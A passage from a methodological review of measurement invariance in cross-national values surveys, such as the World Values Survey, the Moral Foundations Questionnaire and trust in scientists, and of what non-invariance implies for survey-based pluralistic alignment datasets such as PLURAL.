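Tests of the World Values Survey had worse results. One of its best-known measures is an index of "emancipative values" that the political scientist Christian Welzel built from questions about gender equality, divorce and abortion, raising children to be independent, and giving people more say in decisions. Boris Sokolov concluded in 2018 that the index was misspecified as a comparable measure. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the survey's value orientations in 2016 and found, according to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), that the structure and loadings were not similar enough for meaningful comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

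This is a more basic failure than the one in Schwartz's questionnaires. If accepting divorce and wanting independent children are barely correlated in a country, even correlations between the total score and education or income are hard to interpret there. Welzel and colleagues reply that such an index doesn't need invariance to be useful.

The failure also affects research on AI, because Flanders and Nungsari used this survey to relate people's values to their views of AI. If the loadings of the values questions differ between countries, some of the variation they found could come from how the survey measures values, even if the question about AI had no measurement problems.

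Results were better for a survey measure of the liberal notion of democracy. It failed the conventional test of equal intercepts across 60 countries, but researchers found it approximately comparable using alignment optimisation.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is closer to AI ethics because it covers fairness, along with four other moral concerns: care, loyalty, authority and purity. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the questionnaire works satisfactorily within several countries, including Japan, New Zealand, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. But the evidence does not support equal intercepts across cultures, and the review advises against comparing average scores between cultures until someone develops a model that supports them.

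Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised version of the questionnaire in 2023, based on data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). The old questionnaire could have given a country of egalitarians and a country of meritocrats the same fairness score, but the revised one can distinguish them. Although separating the two factors improves the structure, ranking countries on equality still requires evidence that the intercepts match.

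Measures developed outside the West can also work well in other cultures. The same review reports partial scalar invariance for a scale of filial piety across groups in Italy, Malaysia and the United States, although researchers have rarely used such scales outside Chinese-speaking countries.

### Solidarity and trust in scientists

Two recent studies concern attitudes that resemble AI principles more closely than hedonism or tradition do. *Context Matters*, by Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), examines solidarity, one of Jobin's eleven principles. In its data, 36,140 people in 22 countries that were then in the European Union rated their concern for the living conditions of nine groups. Their ratings for three of the groups (Europeans, immigrants and all humans) made up "global solidarity".

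The loadings were similar in every country, but the intercepts differed. Lomazzi had earlier tried to make the countries comparable with alignment optimisation, but too many parameters remained unequal. Much of the problem came from the three global items. In Great Britain, the model's diagnostics suggested that, on a five-point scale, people expressed about 0.6 points less concern for Europeans and about 0.5 points more for humanity than their overall global solidarity predicted.

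Lomazzi and colleagues then looked for features of countries that could explain the unequal intercepts. People in countries that felt closer to Europe expressed more concern for Europeans than their global solidarity predicted. People in cultures that emphasised tradition and loyalty to the group expressed more concern for Europeans and less for immigrants. Lomazzi and colleagues argue that people in different countries picture different groups when they read the words "Europeans" and "immigrants". An "immigrant", for example, could be a Polish plumber or a Syrian refugee.

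This is plausible, but the study did not ask respondents whom they pictured. People who feel close to Europe may understand "Europeans" as everyone else does and care about them more. The intercepts would differ in either case. With 22 countries, the estimates of these effects are also imprecise.

The trust-in-scientists data that Yang and Ma reanalysed also had equal loadings but unequal intercepts. In their main analysis, alignment optimisation recovered only benevolence and openness. It also recovered competence when they left out the survey weights or kept only countries where the four-factor model fitted well. None of these analyses recovered integrity, which is probably the closest of the four factors to an ethical principle.

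The weights give more influence to people from groups that are underrepresented in a sample, such as older or less educated people. The four-factor model fitted acceptably in 10 of the 12 African countries without weights, but in only 4 with them. In Ghana, CFI was 0.969 without weights and 0.761 with them. If the sample included only a few older or less educated Ghanaians, their answers could have dominated the weighted result. They may have had a different idea of what makes a scientist trustworthy, or the weights may have magnified ordinary noise in their answers. In either case, the unweighted result is weak evidence about Ghanaians in general. AI surveys that recruit online are likely to underrepresent the same groups.

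The choice of factors also changed a substantive finding. The original study of these data reported that people with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists less. Yang and Ma did not find this association with the aligned scores. Unaligned scores for the same two factors produced much the same result, so the change came from dropping half of the original construct, not from correcting the intercepts.

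### Political attitudes in 141 countries

In the largest of the recent studies, *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) pooled 1,299 questions from nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies, and placed 1.14 million people on four dimensions. Their method assumes each question works the same way everywhere. As a rough check, they fitted the model separately in five regions and correlated the questions' discriminations (the item-response counterpart of factor loadings) across regions.

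| Dimension | Median correlation between regions |
|---|---|
| Anti-elite sentiment | 0.91 |
| Economic left–right | 0.57 |
| Social liberalism | 0.28 |
| Democratic commitment | Too few shared questions to check |

A question that is a good indicator of distrust in elites in Latin America is usually a good one in Africa too. For social liberalism, how well a question works in one region is a poor predictor of how well it works in another, so Ibrahim and colleagues treat countries' positions on social liberalism as an approximate order. They consider numerical comparisons defensible for anti-elite sentiment. However, a correlation of 0.91 between discriminations does not show that the intercepts match, and the studies of solidarity and trust in scientists found unequal intercepts despite similar loadings.

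Most of the countries appeared in more than one survey programme, and different programmes placed the same population up to about 0.7 standard deviations apart. Consecutive rounds of programmes that repeated their questions differed by only 0.05 to 0.11. Much of the gap between programmes therefore seems to come from the questions, more than from changes in opinion between rounds.

A gap of that size is large compared with the differences between countries. On social liberalism, 24% of the variation is between countries and 76% is among people within them, so the standard deviation of country averages is at most about half that of individuals. Two AI ethics surveys with different questions about fairness could easily produce results for the same country that differ by more than most countries differ from one another.

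The study also includes an example of a familiar word, "left," that has different associations in different countries. In the United States, people who placed themselves further to the left tended to be more liberal on social questions (a correlation of 0.51 between the two scales). In Slovakia, they tended to be somewhat more conservative (−0.20), which Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to the association of "left" with the former communist regimes. The word is familiar in both countries, so familiarity alone doesn't produce a shared meaning.

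### Where the comparisons usually fail

The table shows the CFI at each level for the studies that tested all three.

| Measure | Groups | Same structure | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven values | 20 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Self-transcendence | 49 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 49 | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 49 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
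| Self-enhancement | 49 | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |
| Solidarity | 22 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.896 |
| Trust in scientists | 68 | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.921 |

Requiring equal loadings lowers fit by at most 0.018, while requiring equal intercepts lowers it by at least 0.029. This order follows partly from the method, because each level includes the requirements of the one before, but nothing in the method makes equal intercepts so much harder to meet than equal loadings.

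A likely reason is that many things can move an intercept. A stronger word in the translation, a recent scandal or a national law can make everyone in a country agree a little more with one item. A loading changes only when something alters how closely the item is related to the value, which probably happens less often.

The figures in the structure column are somewhat too favorable because they describe models that researchers had already improved using the same data. Davidov and colleagues got their 0.91 after merging values and adding links, and Lomazzi and colleagues let three pairs of items share extra variation, though these adjustments are defensible.

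There are exceptions in both directions. The World Values Survey orientations and social liberalism had problems with structure or loadings. Oksanen and colleagues' 12-country questionnaire on confidence in learning AI narrowly passed the test of equal intercepts, as did the two-factor scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Pairs or small sets of countries, such as Denmark and Belgium, do better than large ones. But the number of countries doesn't fully explain the differences, since trust in scientists had the most groups in the table and the smallest fall.

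### From general values to AI principles

There is little reason to expect surveys of AI principles to produce better results on intercepts than these. The European Social Survey used probability samples, mostly face-to-face interviews and careful translation, in countries that have a lot in common. Its questions were about everyday matters such as safety, success and helping others. AI ethics surveys usually use online panels, sometimes from different companies in each country, and compare places as different as Germany and China.

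However, the novelty of AI could make the statistical tests easier to pass. People who have never thought about algorithmic transparency may answer every item from a general feeling about AI, which would give the questionnaire the same advantage in these tests as a scale of general attitudes. A passing result is therefore more convincing with evidence that respondents in each country distinguish between the principles.

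Nearly every item in a questionnaire on AI principles mentions AI, so if people in two countries picture different applications, all the answers may shift together and the test of equal intercepts would miss it. The solidarity survey did not have this problem because "Europeans" and "immigrants" each appeared in one item, so the odd answers stood out against the others. Naming a specific application in each AI item would reduce this risk but make the questionnaire longer.

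Researchers also lack a theory like Schwartz's circle for AI ethics principles. When Davidov and colleagues found that achievement and power were inseparable, they could point to Schwartz's theory, which had placed the two values side by side. If privacy merged with accountability in one country and with dignity in another, researchers would have to decide which merger makes sense after seeing the data, and teams in different countries might decide differently.

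Finally, attitudes to AI principles may be less stable than basic values. Ibrahim and colleagues found that social and economic opinions were more strongly correlated among people who followed politics, in the 11 countries where the two clearly went together and the surveys measured political interest. The median correlation was 0.12 in the least interested third and 0.36 in the most interested. Opinions about AI might likewise become more closely linked as people hear more arguments about it. The structure of attitudes would then differ between engineers and the public, and between countries with and without a lively debate. A questionnaire that was invariant across countries one year might not be a few years later, so researchers who track opinion over time would have to repeat the invariance tests in each round.

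## Whether comparisons need invariance at all

So many international questionnaires fail the test of equal intercepts that some researchers now think the test is at fault. If they are right, a survey that fails the test could still rank countries by their concern for fair AI.

A survey might put six items about fair AI to people in 30 countries and rank the countries by their average answers. If, as usually happens, the loadings are similar across countries but the intercepts are not, most methodologists would distrust the ranking. Critics of the invariance requirement would keep it for several reasons, some much better than others.

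### An index made of parts

Christian Welzel, whose index of emancipative values did badly in invariance tests on World Values Survey data, argues that such an index is formative, meaning that it is a sum of parts researchers choose. On this view, "concern for fair AI" could simply mean wanting equal treatment, bias checks and a right to appeal. It would not matter whether people who want one of these also want the others.

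Rudnev called this reasoning authoritarian in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense* (2016). In his account, a researcher declares that a concept exists, finds that the answers in some country aren't consistent with one another, and concludes that people there aren't mature enough to have the concept. *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016) gives Welzel's reply that, by that logic, science would have to ban all normative theory and medicine could not define health.

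Welzel seems right that anyone may define an index, but that doesn't make the ranking valid. Doctors who define health partly by blood pressure still need gauges that give the same reading for the same pressure in Lagos and Oslo. If the item about appeals suggests a lawsuit in one language, the index measures something different in that language. This error is also harder to detect than in a reflective scale, because researchers don't expect the parts of a formative index to correlate and so wouldn't take an odd pattern of answers as a sign of a problem.

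Welzel also defends national averages as especially reliable. Averaging 1,500 answers removes most of the random error, but it doesn't remove a shift in how everyone in a country answers, however many people take part.

### Answers near the end of the scale

Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart (2021) added a mathematical argument in *Non-Invariance*. When a country's average is close to either end of a rating scale, the answers have little room to vary, and the factor model can find unequal parameters even if everyone understands the items the same way. In a later reply to critics, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues call non-invariance an artefact of differences between group averages on such scales.

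The item response formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a yes-or-no item works identically in two countries, with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. In the first country, most people's concern is near 0, where half say yes, and a rise of 0.1 in concern raises that share by about 2.5 percentage points. In the second, most people's concern is near 2.2, where 90% say yes, and the same rise adds about 0.9 points. In a linear factor model, the item's loading in the second country would be little more than a third of its loading in the first.

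This is a real problem for AI principles, because nearly everyone endorses them. But it counts against the linear model more than against the requirement of invariance. An item response model fitted to the same answers would recover equal discriminations and difficulties, so the item would show no problem. Crowding at one end of a scale also can't easily explain the British answers in the solidarity survey, which were lower than expected on the question about Europeans but higher than expected on the one about humanity.

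### A standard made for selecting individuals

In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) object to the origin of the invariance requirement, which grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes selection. If a university admits students by a test, two applicants of equal ability should have the same chance of admission whichever group they belong to. Researchers who compare societies aren't selecting among them, and Kusano and colleagues consider the assumptions behind the selection standard mostly irrelevant to such comparisons.

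The history is a weak argument by itself. Anyone who says that Country A is more concerned about fair AI than Country B is claiming that their scores differ because their levels of concern differ. Unequal intercepts are a specific reason to doubt that.

In one respect, the standard works better for comparing averages than for comparing individuals. Suppose a questionnaire has equal loadings, intercepts and error variances in two countries, the factor means are 0 and 1, and 80% of the variation in scores within each country reflects real differences in concern. Someone whose score corresponds to 0.5 on the factor probably has a true level of about 0.4 in the first country and 0.6 in the second, because scores include random error and the best estimate is therefore a little closer to the person's national average. The two national averages are comparable, but people from different countries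 with the same score still differ in expected concern.

Kusano and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask researchers to decide in advance what the scale is for and what is "cultural" about the thing it measures. For example, people in a country with corrupt courts might agree less with the appeal item than their other answers predict. That difference is a finding for a researcher who wants to know which safeguards people support, but an error for one who wants to know how much people mind unfair AI. Partial and approximate invariance adjust for the difference in either case, which may be one reason to prefer not adjusting for it, as Kusano and colleagues do.

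### Expected relations as a substitute

Both groups of critics would instead judge a score by whether it relates to other variables as expected. Welzel and colleagues report that non-invariance made no difference to how their measures related to other variables. Kusano and colleagues demonstrate the approach with the General System Justification Scale, which measures how far people see their society's existing arrangements as fair and legitimate. They argue that a network of expected relations can show that differences between groups are meaningful even if the scale fails the invariance criteria.

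For the fairness ranking, a researcher might predict that concern is higher in countries with stronger laws against discrimination, then check whether the scores correlate with the strength of those laws.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman and colleagues reply that this check assumes what it should establish, because a correlation across countries is meaningful only if the country scores are comparable. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues, tested this by simulation and found that unequal intercepts could weaken, strengthen or suppress correlations between countries' scores and outside measures, depending on how the bias was related to the construct.

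An invented example shows all three effects. In this example, true concern for fair AI correlates at 0.6 with the strength of anti-discrimination law across many countries. The survey score is true concern plus a bias from the wording, and the bias varies half as much between countries as true concern does.

| How the bias is related to the law | Correlation between score and law |
|---|---|
| No bias at all | 0.60 |
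| Unrelated | 0.54 |
| Higher where the law is strong (correlation of 0.8) | 0.76 |
| Lower where the law is strong (correlation of −0.8) | 0.23 |

The last two rows assume that bias and concern are related only through the law. The third row is worrying because, where the law is strong, people may have learned to condemn "discrimination" in surveys, and so agree more readily than equally concerned people elsewhere. If so, the score correlates with the law more strongly than a perfect measure of concern would, and a researcher who judged it by whether it had the expected correlations would think it excellent.

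Thirty countries are also too few for a precise check. An observed correlation of 0.54 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.75, which covers most of the range in the table. A correlation is also evidence only about the scores as a whole. With the harmless kind of bias in the second row, scores and true concern still correlate at 0.89, but neighboring countries in the ranking could easily be in the wrong order.

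Fischer, Karl and colleagues take a middle position in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*. They agree with Welzel and colleagues that a factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they argue that a score can show the expected relations and still be biased. The example above supports this. Expected relations are still worth testing, since a score that fails to show them is suspect whatever its loadings are, but these tests can't replace checking individual items for bias.

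A researcher also cannot remove that bias by adjusting the total score for differences in age or education between the samples, as the commentary on Kusano and colleagues points out. If a translation lowers everyone's answer to one item, it does so at every age, so adjusting for age doesn't correct it.

### Is there a correct answer to compare with?

The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke make what is probably the most serious case against the requirement. They start from the gap between two countries on each item. If the loadings are equal, and each item's gap is divided by its loading, it has two parts:

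Δᵢ = α + dᵢ

Here α is the overall difference between the countries and dᵢ is the part specific to item i. Scalar invariance requires every dᵢ to be zero. Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no reason to insist on this. A survey can report an average gap even though the gap varies between items, just as a drug trial can report an average effect even though the drug helps some patients more than others.

Defenders of invariance answer that comparisons should reflect true differences, not differences in measurement. But researchers observe the factor only through the answers, so what counts as the true difference depends on how they treat the dᵢ. In the earlier example with three fairness items, partial invariance and alignment optimisation treat the appeal item as an outlier and report no difference in concern, while weighting the items equally gives a gap of −0.2 points. "No difference" was correct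 there because the example stipulated that a translator had spoiled the appeal item. A researcher with only the numbers could not know that. Robitzsch and Lüdtke make the same point about simulation studies, whose designers decide in advance what the truth is.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke object to partial invariance because, when researchers free an item for some countries, they compare different pairs of countries on different items. The gap between Poland and Germany may rest on one set of items and the gap between Poland and Austria on another. Defenders of invariance often warn against comparing apples with oranges, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke think partial invariance does this. They would keep every item unless there is non-statistical evidence, such as a bad translation, that it works differently in some countries for reasons unrelated to the construct.

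They also suggest reporting non-invariance as extra uncertainty. This can be tried with the AI Attitude Scale data, in which Americans scored higher than Poles on all four items, by an average of 0.71 points. The four gaps have a standard deviation of 0.41. If the four items are treated as a sample of the questions that could have been asked, the standard error of the average gap is 0.41 / √4, or about 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.06 to 1.35. Americans probably are more favourable to AI on items of this kind, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, and most of that uncertainty would remain even if each country had a million respondents.

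The same calculation would usually sort the 30 countries into a few broad groups instead of 30 separate ranks. That is a much weaker result than the critics' rhetoric suggests, and close to what a cautious defender of invariance would say. Like invariance tests, the method cannot detect a shift that raises scores on all the items equally.

The personality psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner (2024) also doubt that comparisons should depend on invariance. One practical reason they give is that the scale of factor scores changes from one dataset to the next, which makes the scores awkward for following a country over time. A plain average of answers from 1 to 5 keeps the same scale in every survey round, although a score of 4 need not mean the same level of concern each time.

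### A nonsense word that passed

These critics mainly argue that a scale can fail the test and still be useful, but John Protzko argued that a scale can also pass while measuring nothing. In his experiment, 1,500 American adults answered five items about free will. He then randomly assigned 782 of them to answer five items about searching for meaning in life, and 718 to answer matching items about "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine invented for a thought experiment about translation. He analyzed the meaning and gavagai items as if they were one questionnaire given to two groups.

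| What the model holds equal | CFI | RMSEA | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 0.983 | 0.063 | 272 |
| Loadings | 0.981 | 0.063 | 302 |
| Intercepts as well | 0.977 | 0.066 | 360 |
| Error variances as well | 0.922 | 0.116 | 1,039 |

The scales have equal loadings and intercepts by the usual CFI cutoff. A researcher who didn't know about the experiment could then report which group was searching harder for meaning. The nonsense items were even more coherent than the real ones, with standardised loadings from 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.81 to 0.93.

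*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reanalyses this experiment along with four others and reaches the opposite conclusion. The table shows why. Chi-square rose by 30 when the model held the loadings equal and by 57 when it held the intercepts equal too. Each step added eight constraints, and both rises are far larger than chance would produce. Strict invariance failed by any standard. The free-will items also made the test too easy to pass, because they really were the same for both groups and accounted for half the constraints on loadings and intercepts.

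Two of the other experiments tested the invariance tests more fairly. Some participants watched a video that taught the rules behind a type of puzzle, and invariance failed between them and people who had not seen it. The tests can evidently detect a known extra influence on the answers.

The chi-square test and the error variances did show a problem in Protzko's data, but most applied researchers discount or skip these checks. A 30-country survey with large samples would almost certainly fail both, even with a good questionnaire. Defenders of invariance testing can't easily use the strictest standard to answer Protzko and then a looser one to approve their own comparisons.

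Another reply is that "gavagai" meant something to some of the people who read it. About 65% said they did not know what it was, while the rest guessed meaning or purpose, happiness, money or sexual pleasure. Someone who read "gavagai" as purpose was answering nearly the same questions as the other group. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* tested this with items from a questionnaire on whether intelligence can change, replacing "intelligence" with "gavagai". About 81% of participants gave the word some meaning, and their answers had a different structure from those of the rest.

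A second study in the same paper used invented adjectives such as "cethonit" and "wirington". A factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, but the pattern came from response styles, such as choosing the midpoint or disagreeing with everything.

Some AI principles may be nearly meaningless to many respondents. A person who has never heard of algorithmic transparency can still rate its importance, either by guessing what it means or by giving the rating they usually give on surveys. Researchers could estimate how common this is by adding an invented principle to the questionnaire. If people in one country rate it nearly as highly as transparency, their rating of transparency deserves little trust.

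Protzko's data are also a problem for the critics. Belief in free will correlated at 0.30 with the real scale, and the pooled results imply a correlation of about 0.25 with the nonsense "gavagai" scale. If a researcher had expected a modest positive correlation, the gavagai scale would have passed that check too.

### Two mistakes about the test

Much of the dispute comes from overinterpreting results. Unequal intercepts don't prove that countries have different concepts of fairness, though researchers sometimes conclude this, because intercepts can also differ among people who share a concept. Equal loadings and intercepts don't prove that people share a concept either, since even items using the nonsense word "gavagai" passed the usual test.

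*Don't let MI be misunderstood* proposes treating invariance as a causal question. Researchers would draw a diagram of what might influence each answer and use it to work out why an item works differently across countries. For the appeal item, country might affect answers through trust in courts or through translation. To separate the two, the survey could also measure trust in courts. If the item works the same way across countries among people with equal trust, the translation is probably sound and the difference comes from trust in courts. If it still works differently, the researcher should check the wording with the translator.

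The commentary on Kusano and colleagues recommends a similar approach and agrees with them that invariance should no longer be a precondition for comparing groups, though the two papers' titles suggest more disagreement.

### What would count as evidence for the ranking

The positions lead to different demands on a researcher who wants to publish the 30-country ranking.

| Position | Evidence that would support the ranking | Evidence that would count against it |
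|---|---|---|
| Welzel and colleagues | National scores correlate with laws or behaviour as theory predicts | The predicted correlations are missing |
| Kusano and colleagues | The same, with the purpose of the scale stated in advance and method bias separated from culture | The gaps follow differences in method, such as online and face-to-face interviews |
| Robitzsch and Lüdtke | Sound translation, a defensible choice of items, and gaps that are large compared with their variation across items | A gap that depends on one or two items |
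| Meuleman and colleagues | Loadings and intercepts that are equal, or nearly so | Large differences in intercepts that nobody can explain or model |

Even researchers who accept the invariance requirement disagree about how to apply it. According to Yang and Ma, some first fit the model in each country separately and deal with the problem cases, while others consider a good fit in every country unrealistic and start with all the countries together. The choice could determine whether a ranking includes 30 countries or 22.

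One project could collect most of the evidence in the table. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, argue for a quality framework of this broader kind, which draws on causal inference and on research into bias and survey error. For the fairness ranking, the most useful addition would be a criterion from outside the questionnaire. National averages for fairness and privacy might correlate only because people in some countries agree with every statement. That habit can't affect how many people challenge an automated decision when a letter tells them they may. Behaviour also depends on other things, including whether the courts work, so one such measure would not be enough.

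The ranking should also stay stable under changes that ought not to matter, such as leaving out one of the six items. If that moves a country from fifth to fourteenth, a high correlation with the law or a CFI just inside the limit is not a good reason to publish its rank. The case for calling the top eight countries more concerned is fairly strong if the same eight stay at the top whichever item is left out, provided the researcher has checked for answering habits that raise every score.

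A more radical proposal is to stop using identical items. Researchers in each country write their own items for an agreed construct, collect answers without translating anything, and rank the items by their loadings. Before testing invariance, they match the highest-loading Indian item with the highest-loading German one, and so on down the list. An item on quotas could be paired with an item on the right to appeal. This method could show whether concern for fairness forms a single factor in both countries, but not which country has more of it, because agreement with quotas and agreement with a right to appeal have no common zero point.

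## What non-invariance would do to pluralistic alignment targets

An error in a survey-based ranking of countries misleads its readers. If a developer trains a model on the same survey, the error also affects how the model treats its users. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect or serve people with different values, instead of applying a single averaged set of values. Much of this work takes its alignment target from surveys. The target is the values, preferences or distribution of opinions that developers want a model to match.

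*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a bank's AI should set aside some loans for groups that banks used to exclude. Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents every reasonable answer. Under *steerable pluralism*, it answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of a libertarian or a Dalit activist. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as a particular population would, so if 55% of Indians favour setting loans aside, 55% of its replies would be in favour.

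### What each form compares

Matching one population's answers to one question requires the least. The target is

P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x, G)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in population G who give that answer. The formula contains no construct and no second country, so the developer doesn't need measurement invariance between countries. Even if the Hindi for "set aside" suggests charity, 55% is still how people answered the Hindi question. The developer needs a good sample and has to put the same question to the model.

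The resulting claim covers only that question. A developer who expects the model to answer new questions about lending as Indians would is treating the survey answer as a sign of an underlying attitude, and needs evidence that it is one. Comparing countries also requires checking for effects of translation and survey mode, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn can look like differences in preference. They also show how a match for a whole population can hide errors about groups within it. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

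For a model steered to a named group, the obvious test is whether steering brings it closer to that group's own answers. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

Δ = D(P₀, P_G) − D(P_S, P_G)

where D measures distance, P₀ is the model's answers without steering, P_S is its answers with steering, and P_G is the group's answers. Every term refers to the same group, so this test doesn't need invariance across groups either. Steering by a construct does. Suppose a developer uses survey scores to build a dial for concern about privacy and offers it worldwide. Turning it up by one step means the same increase in concern everywhere only if the loadings are equal, and a setting of 4 means the same level of concern only if the intercepts are equal too.

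An Overton-pluralistic model needs a list of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping people's answers to an open question, then polling people on which are reasonable and requiring a minimum level of support. Small differences in how people answer the poll can remove a view from the list, but only if its support is near that minimum. Suppose a quarter of the people in each of two countries think loan quotas are defensible, and the list includes any view that at least 20% of the population call "reasonable". In Country A, 90% of those who think quotas are defensible use the word, which is 22.5% of the population. In Country B, the translation is closer to "wise" and only 60% of them use it, which is 15% of the population. The model would then explain the case for quotas in A and omit it in B. None of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria drew up such lists separately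 for countries or subgroups.

Ranking or averaging populations on a construct requires much more, as does adding up individuals' ratings.

| Target | What the developer compares | What must hold across groups |
|---|---|---|
| One population's answers to one question | The model with that population | Nothing |
| A named group's perspective, from its own answers | The model with that group, steered and unsteered | Nothing |
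| Every view that each group finds reasonable | Support for each view with a minimum | The view and the word "reasonable" mean the same |
| One privacy dial for all countries | The effect of a step, and the level at each setting | Equal loadings, and equal intercepts for the levels |
| A ranking or average of countries on a construct | Factor means | Equal loadings and intercepts, at least approximately |
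| A sum of individual ratings | The strength of different people's preferences | A common scale for individuals as well as groups |

"Nothing" in the first two rows refers only to comparisons between groups. Within a group, the sample can still be poor or the question can be confusing.

### How PLURAL turns a survey into advice

The dataset *PLURAL* shows how survey answers become an alignment target. To build it, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practices, such as attending religious services.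 This separates what people want from what they think is already happening.

Agarwal and colleagues then drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, sampling in proportion to sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers, and wrote five triplets. Each triplet contains a request for advice, a reply the person should prefer and a reply the person should reject. In one, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against it. A second step made the replies longer and more natural. Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 triplets, although five triplets per person per group, with 2,000 people and 41 groups, would make 410,000.

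To test the data, they trained separate versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on the triplets from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred replies than the rejected ones.

If the survey questions were not invariant, the damage would probably occur when the language model converts a numeric answer into advice. Because the model is instructed to take sides, someone who marks 6 out of 10 on whether divorce is justifiable may get much the same triplets as someone who marks 10. That would partly remove the effect of a habit of choosing or avoiding extreme numbers, but it would magnify small shifts near the middle.

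As an invented example, suppose 55% of a country's people would answer 6 or higher, including 12% who would answer exactly 6, and the language model treats 6 and above as approval. If a harsher translation lowers everyone's answer by one point, only 43% count as approving, so most of the triplets have disapproval as the preferred reply. A developer who compared the survey averages would see a modest error, but the trained model might give users advice that is the opposite of what most people in the country think.

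Training also has to extend the pattern to topics the survey didn't cover. In earlier tests of the World Values Survey, attitudes didn't group together in the same way everywhere. If Americans who accept divorce also want their children to be independent, but Zimbabweans who accept it don't, a model that learned mostly from American text may infer the second attitude from the first when it advises Zimbabweans. The survey's breadth should limit this problem, but no survey covers everything people ask a chatbot.

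### What the tests of PLURAL can detect

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the triplets preserved differences between countries. A classifier correctly identified a person's country 89.4% of the time from the original answers and 78.0% of the time from the triplets. Guessing among the five countries would be right 20% of the time. They take this as evidence that the differences in values survived. But a classifier can also recognise a country by translation errors and answering habits, so the result shows only that differences in answers survived, whatever caused them.

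The main test used a separate source, the GLOBE study, which scored societies on nine cultural dimensions using surveys of about 17,300 middle managers. The trained models answered 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error was the average distance between these scores and the country's GLOBE scores. Training reduced this error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India).

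This calculation subtracts managers' survey scores from a language model's scores as if both came from the same scale. If Indian managers tend to choose high numbers, a model that reflected their values perfectly would still have an error. The errors are also large. For India, training reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943, still nearly twice the average pairwise distance between the five countries' GLOBE profiles (0.494).

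The trained models also resembled one another far more than the countries did, with an average distance of 0.089, about 18% of the distance between the countries. If the Indian and Japanese models are about that far apart, the Japanese model's error for India can be at most about 1.03, so training on Japanese answers would have produced at least three-quarters of the improvement for India. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a change that the five models share. Agarwal and colleagues considered this possibility, and when they repeated the test on two other models, they chose Brazil partly because its profile is further from the global average than India's. The error fell by 6% to 7%, though they had not adjusted the training settings for those models.

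The human evaluation does not need a common scale, because people only chose which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. Evaluators chose the trained model's reply over the original model's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not significantly better than chance. They compared the trained models only with the original and with a model trained on another preference dataset. Having Indians compare the Indian model with the Japanese one would be more informative.

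A training method that loses 82% of the differences between countries probably loses many of the false differences too, which gives some accidental protection. Training directly on the preferred replies, without the rejected ones, retained up to 30% of the differences instead of 18%. As methods improve, models will reproduce more of the differences in the survey, so it will matter more whether those differences are real.

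### American and German raters

Developers can also skip the values survey and ask people to rate a model's replies. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. They first read a definition of each term in English or German.

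Ali and colleagues expected their definitions to ensure consistent interpretation across cultures, but definitions can only encourage it. They defined emotional awareness as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, and people can disagree about whether blunt advice does that. With a single rating per dimension, researchers can't use a factor model to test whether cultures interpret the dimension the same way.

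Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions. As with RAISE, similar ratings are not evidence of invariance. Other groups differed more clearly. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. A general habit of choosing high numbers probably doesn't explain the racial difference, because Black and White participants gave similar ratings for toxicity and bias. Black participants may have had a more generous standard for emotional awareness or noticed something in the replies that White participants missed.

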